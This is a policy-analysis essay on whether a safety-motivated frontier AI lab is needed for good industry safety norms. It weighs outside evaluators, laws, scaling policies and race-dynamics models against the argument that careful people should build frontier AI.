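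The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before any of the events in the table. It is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI of any kind. NIST didn't need a frontier developer to adopt it first. In October 2023, Meta, an ordinary developer, announced a programme in which companies would try the framework out on generative AI and report back to NIST. One aim was to find out how companies were using it in practice, which suggests that this was not well known.

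Meta described this programme in its reply to the British government, but named no thresholds there. It was therefore helping to test an outside standard about sixteen months before it published a policy of the kind METR had proposed. The standard may have improved other things Meta did, but Meta published its thresholds only after promising to do so by a specific date.

### The verdicts

For each of the main cases, the table gives the strongest kind of dependence that the evidence supports at each stage. "Law" means a legal duty can replace a developer's consent, and a dash means the stage doesn't apply.

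| Case | Evidence | Proposal | Adoption | Checking or upkeep | Counts against the claim? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policies: invention and first adoption | Existence | Existence | Safety-lab, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind count | Cooperation | Yes for invention; no for first adoption | Fairly sure |
| Scaling policies: spread through Seoul | – | Existence | Cooperation; perhaps safety-lab | Law for publishing; cooperation for the rest | Partly | Moderately sure |
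| Tests of public and open-weight models | Existence | – | – | Existence | Not alone, since evidence isn't a norm | Very sure |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Cooperation | Existence | Cooperation; perhaps safety-lab | Cooperation | Unclear, since Anthropic took part | Unsure |
| Embedded evaluators | Cooperation | Existence | Cooperation; probably safety-lab for employee-like access | Cooperation | Not yet | Unsure until 2027 |
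| Illinois's audit law | Law | Existence | Law | Law, with some cooperation | Yes | Fairly sure, but no audits until 2028 |
| UK and US institutes | Existence for released models; cooperation for others | – | Effect not shown | Same as for evidence | Not shown | Unsure |
| Company ratings | Existence | None | Effect not shown | Existence; partly law | No | Moderately sure |
| International AI Safety Report | Existence | – | Effect not shown | – | No | Moderately sure |
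| US risk management framework | None | None | Cooperation; effect not shown | – | No | Moderately sure |

Illinois's law is the clearest counterexample to the claim that norm-setting requires safety-motivated labs. Legislators imposed a duty on developers regardless of their motives, and it went beyond what California and New York required. The Seoul summit is the next clearest, because it got Meta and several other ordinary companies to publish policies that competition had not led them to publish. However, the three early adopters had made the summit's request easier to accept.

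METR's proposal, the counterexample critics cite most often, shows only that people who don't build frontier models can think of good norms for them. It doesn't show that an outside body can get a norm adopted without a safety-motivated lab, because Anthropic was the first to adopt it. What happened after Seoul is better evidence for that.

Ratings, expert reports and the US framework show that people can describe good practice without a safety-motivated lab. They fail as counterexamples because nobody has shown that they changed a frontier developer's conduct. But this doesn't show that outside bodies need such a lab to change developers' conduct, because Anthropic was at the frontier for almost the whole period and its presence did not visibly increase their effect.

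## What each kind of dependence implies for the argument for building

A law like Illinois's shows that legislators can impose a norm on developers whatever the developers' motives, but that does not settle whether careful people should build frontier AI. In the version that rests on norms, the argument for building has four premises:

1. Companies will build frontier AI whatever careful people do.
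2. How dangerous it is depends on the industry's norms.
3. Good enough norms will arise only if there is a safety-motivated lab at the frontier.
4. That lab removes more risk than it adds by speeding up the race.

So careful people should build frontier AI.

The moral case for building depends heavily on premise 1. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, thinks the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) don't currently justify the risk of anyone developing it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it anyway. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether that makes building right, but is confident that anyone who builds for this reason takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances. On that view, a careful lab should try to make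 premise 1 false rather than simply accept it.

Premise 3 is stronger than the argument needs. Let *p* be the chance of good enough norms with the lab and *q* the chance without it. Let *L* be how much such norms lower the chance of catastrophe, and *a* how much the lab raises that chance by speeding up the race. The lab reduces risk overall if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *a*.

Suppose good norms would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the lab raises the chance of getting them from 20% to 60%, it removes 4 points of risk and is worth having if it adds less than 4 points. Premise 3 is false in this case because the norms could arise without the lab, but the case for building may still succeed. Now suppose good norms are impossible without the lab and only 10% likely with it. Premise 3 is true, but the lab removes just 1 point of risk. A critic who finds one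 good norm that arose without a careful lab refutes premise 3 as worded but may barely weaken the case for building.

### Dependence on models and on cooperation

Existence dependence doesn't support premise 3. If other companies will build frontier AI anyway, as premise 1 holds, METR will have models to test whether or not Anthropic exists. A defender could give up premise 1 and argue that evaluators need careful people to build the models because nobody else will, but then the careful people would be creating the danger that the evaluators want to measure. If careful people only cause the models to be built sooner, they also bring about the danger sooner. Without them, evaluators might get models to test a year later, but wouldn't need them until then.

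Cooperation dependence supports premise 3 only if no other developer would cooperate, even under public pressure or a legal requirement. This looks false for access in general, since OpenAI, Google and Meta have all let METR examine internal models and the EU can demand access to models on its market. It is more plausible for the deepest access, because only Anthropic has given evaluators roughly the access an employee gets, and no law yet requires that.

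Checking compliance is different, because an evaluator needs the cooperation of the company it is checking. The companies that most need checking are presumably the careless ones, and Anthropic can't give evaluators access to another company, such as xAI. So for this stage, cooperation dependence is a better argument for passing laws than for founding a careful lab, unless the lab's example changes what careless companies do. Amodei evidently doesn't expect example alone to be enough, since he also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies when he committed Anthropic to them in September.

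In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky suggests that public pressure may also lead companies whose leaders don't take AI risk seriously to hire people who do. He thinks this works only if the pressure responds to what companies do and not just to the text of their policies. Outside bodies can help by comparing the two. An ordinary developer could then have staff who want to work with evaluators, even if the company as a whole isn't motivated by safety.

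### What safety-lab dependence would establish

Safety-lab dependence directly supports premise 3. If METR and the other outside bodies could achieve little without a safety-motivated lab, then they can't substitute for one, which rules out one of the main alternatives. Ordinary developers and their insurers might still develop good norms, but few people on either side of this dispute would count on it. Premise 4 would remain open, as would the question of what careful people should do. The table lists four options and what else each would require.

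| What careful people might do | What they would also have to show |
|---|---|
| Keep an existing lab at the frontier | Norms still depend on it today, whatever it did in the past |
| Try to put that lab in the lead | The extra influence of first place outweighs the extra speed |
| Support a second such lab | The first might fail or change, and the second would not |
| Found a new one | It could reach the frontier in time, and its founders could not do as much elsewhere |

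Amodei has argued for trying to lead. In October he replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he found hard to reconcile with its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. But a company can be at the frontier without leading, and Amodei's November footnote accepts that the race to the top works to some extent from behind. He also agreed that Anthropic could have handled one item on Calvin's list better, its comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

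Karnofsky has a better argument for leading. He compares the leader to a player who offers a draw. An offer to slow down is more credible from a company that looks likely to win, because rivals could attribute the same offer from a losing company to weakness.

A lead can also give other people time to prepare. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it shared them with a few partners trying to protect computer systems from attack. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A leader that cared only about revenue might have sold Mythos to everyone in February, and defenders would have had a shorter head start.

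This benefit requires a lead of several months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which wouldn't leave time for much research.

A second careful lab is mostly useful as insurance in case the first stops being careful. Suppose each lab has an even chance of staying safety-motivated for the next five years. With one lab, the chance that at least one does is 50%. A second raises it to 75% and a third to 87.5%, so each adds half as much as the one before, while the third may speed up the race as much as the first did. These figures overstate the benefit because they assume that the labs change independently, when in practice the same investors and competitors would put pressure on all of them.

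Founding a new lab in 2026 is even harder to justify. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. A newcomer would need to raise money on a similar scale, and would probably hire many of its first researchers away from Anthropic. Someone persuaded by all four premises could apply for a job at Anthropic instead.

### What a willing lab adds

Defenders of building can argue that a careful lab makes a large enough difference to how soon good norms arrive and how demanding they are. They don't have to claim that outside bodies would be helpless without such a lab.

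Dependence on access most clearly supports the argument for building. A willing lab can admit evaluators long before a law compels it to, so they learn sooner what to ask for. A regulator may eventually force every developer to admit assessors, who will do a better job if some of them have already spent a year inside a frontier company.

Law may also depend on a willing lab, if regulators find it easier to require what developers already do. One of Karnofsky's aims in 2023 was for companies' voluntary practices to become a floor for regulation if politicians took AI risk seriously. He says that the officials involved care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, though he adds that this may not last. If he is right, expensive practices matter most to this argument. Any company may publish a policy, but only a safety-motivated lab is likely to try a practice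 that costs it money, and legislators may assume that such a practice is unworkable until some company tries it.

But a lab that helps write a law can also weaken it, as critics said of Anthropic's leaked draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in the bill's defence that it put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies to this defence that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they would settle for. He doubts that this one was better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

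Anthropic then changed its public position. In the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should mainly set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Critics who don't build AI models seem to have improved what the careful lab was asking for. That is encouraging for outside bodies, but it also suggests that the lab's help with legislation is more useful when someone is scrutinizing it.

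Defenders can also argue that a norm still needs a sponsor after it starts, especially if it is expensive and hard to check. This is plausible for employee-like access but less persuasive for norms that have become law. A sponsor can also lose interest, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause.

Karnofsky's current account of how norms spread offers some support to both sides. He used to imagine companies competing over the text of their policies, but he now expects some companies to do good things because they have employees who believe in them, and the others to race to match "the visible aspects" of those things. A careful lab is a natural place for such employees to work. But if rivals copy only what they can see, someone outside the companies has to notice when they leave out the rest.

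### Whether the lab speeds up the race

Premise 4 fails if a careful lab adds more risk by accelerating AI than it removes by improving norms. Zarkesh (2026) makes this objection from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter. The letter credits the company with important precedents on safety and transparency, and with real sacrifices. It also says that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers who train their models on Claude's answers, and adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself.

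Calvin's list supports the same conclusion. It includes a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but under premise 4 a frontier developer's ordinary business still has to be counted as a downside.

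Some of the benefits may also be smaller than they seem. One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI faster, including at Anthropic. The company now sponsors a norm against letting that process run unchecked. If Anthropic helped cause the problem sooner, it can't count the norm's full value as a benefit of its existence, since without Anthropic the world might not have needed the norm until later.

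Anthropic has at least begun to restrain itself. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that it is delaying training of its latest model by at least six weeks. It is also piloting a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, the company makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, or about 21 months' worth if it makes no progress for six weeks.

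OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, went first in proposing a common measure of AI capability. It published a new safety framework on 18 November, and four days later its chief scientist proposed using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Both came before Amodei's essay, so the two industry-wide safety principles that OpenAI published within hours of the essay are weaker evidence of a race to the top than their timing suggests. OpenAI also published its own models' perplexity figures. Zarkesh says that labs guard such figures extremely closely, and calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh also acknowledges that OpenAI may believe a limit based on perplexity would suit it.

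### Why good motives might not slow a race

A lab that worries about catastrophe might race less than others, but that depends on what it thinks will happen if it slows down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt every company, whoever caused it. In this model, the size of the disaster doesn't affect a company's decision to wait or deploy. In a simplified version, a company gains *V* by winning and loses *D* in a disaster, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *r*, whichever company wins. The company's expected payoff is *V* − *rD* if it wins and −*rD* if it loses, so winning is better by *V*, however large *D* is.

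Now suppose a careful lab thinks its own AI would cause a disaster with probability *c*, lower than *r*. It then values winning over losing by *V* + (*r* − *c*)*D*, so the worse the possible disaster, the more reason it has to race. If it is right about *c*, that may be good for everyone. But if *r* is 10% and the lab estimates *c* at 8% when the true figure is 11%, because racing has made it cut corners, then its concern for humanity leads it to race when that concern should count against racing.

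The sum leaves out the possibility that both companies slow down, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's AI passes a safety threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the gap grows. Firms that count some of society's losses as their own find it easier to keep to a slower pace together. Good motives therefore help in this model, where one firm's restraint can support the other's.

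Which model fits better depends partly on how much the companies trust each other, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's justification for building damages that trust. The company's case for pushing the frontier relies on rivals being less trustworthy. Thinking better of OpenAI would make it harder for Anthropic's staff to justify their own work, so they have a motive to keep thinking badly of it. Zarkesh believes this has already held back cooperation within the United States and with China. If so, believing premise 3 does harm that should be counted under premise 4.

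Some experimental evidence also suggests that circumstances matter more than temperament. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which unsafe development was faster but riskier. Their choices depended on their position in the race and on what had happened in earlier rounds. Once the analysis accounted for these, participants' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict how often they chose the unsafe option. These analyses were exploratory, and an attitude to risk in a game is not the same as a moral commitment. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a careful lab would stay careful if it fell behind, or that its rivals would if it took the lead.

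### Whether the lab's motives last

Premises 3 and 4 both assume that the lab stays safety-motivated. Zarkesh describes Anthropic moving gradually from being unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, to planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing a push towards self-improving AI as desirable. At each stage, people who believed that Anthropic was better for the world than its competitors had an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Thompson (2026) likewise argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

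Amodei's reply to Calvin is the best evidence on the other side. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he says hurt Anthropic commercially. The company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back. Its biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point. It supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them, in ways the public couldn't easily see.

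So the motives have not disappeared, but nobody knows whether they would hold up under more pressure. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Karnofsky, who doubts that any frontier company would pause alone, defends weighing safety against business needs. He argues that a lab that gave business no weight wouldn't stay competitive, and that other developers wouldn't copy its practices. This is a reasonable defence of compromise, but it makes it hard to say in advance which compromises would go too far.

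Careful people might also do as much good elsewhere. Carlsmith knows several who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he thinks they are right to be there. If he is right, a company can benefit from safety-motivated staff without being safety-motivated itself. Those staff would have less say over what it releases, but they would be improving the developer that most needed it.

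Carlsmith also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent, at the expense of nonprofits, governments and other AI companies. This matters particularly for outside bodies such as METR, which already has more requests for assessments than it can easily handle. If a lab gives METR excellent access but hires the people who might have used it, METR could end up no better off.

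Even so, when Carlsmith imagines the AI industry with and without Anthropic, he feels worse about it without Anthropic. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He was about to start work there, but he doesn't seem to be just promoting his new employer, since he also wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, agrees that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The two seem to disagree more about how much harm Anthropic does in the process than about whether it helps with norms. No one has a good estimate of that harm, and studying outside bodies won't provide one.

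### The limit of the counterexamples

Suppose a parliament had passed a law, before any frontier models existed, requiring every future developer to show that its AI was safe before using it. The law would not have depended on frontier models, developers' cooperation or safety-motivated labs, so it would be a perfect counterexample to premise 3. But engineers would still have to find out how to make a powerful model safe, and some people think they can do this only by building such models.

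The research part of the case for building would be unaffected even if METR had invented every safety norm in the industry. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, Anthropic's leaders believe that nobody can solve the problem of aligning highly capable AI separately from developing it. On this account, the strategy makes sense under three conditions, none of which concerns norms: there is no good theory of how these systems work, experiments on current models are the best source of information, and there is no clearly better plan that avoids keeping up with the most advanced models.

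Norms can make the research less urgent. If a law stopped everyone from building superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely, researchers could take their time. Carlsmith supports restraint of this kind, but he thinks people should also work on making frontier systems safe, partly because many forms of restraint are meant to allow time for that work. Someone who accepts premise 1 will doubt that such a law would hold.

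Critics therefore need a separate answer to the research argument, and the three kinds of dependence can help them find one. Safety research may need frontier models to exist, a developer to share them, or a safety-motivated lab to own them. Few published safety papers have needed frontier access, and open-weight models now trail the best public models by months. The claim that researchers need their own models is most convincing for experiments on training. To learn whether a change early in training makes the finished model more honest, someone has to train a large model with that change. An ordinary developer might agree to do this if it expected a better product, but it would have little reason to spend heavily on an experiment that could only help its competitors.

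Racing can also reduce the value of the research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model from Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a company's capabilities stay below the level it knows how to handle. Much safety research measures how close the company is to that level. These measurements, like an evaluator's warnings, prevent a disaster only if the company stops when they show it is too close, and a racing company will find it hard to stop.

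A lab that wanted only to do this research would not have to lead the industry or set an example. It would need large models, perhaps a few months behind the frontier, and freedom to experiment on them. But it would still have to pay for its training runs. Anthropic pays for its own by selling models that compete with everyone else's, so the research argument depends on premise 4 as much as the argument about norms does.
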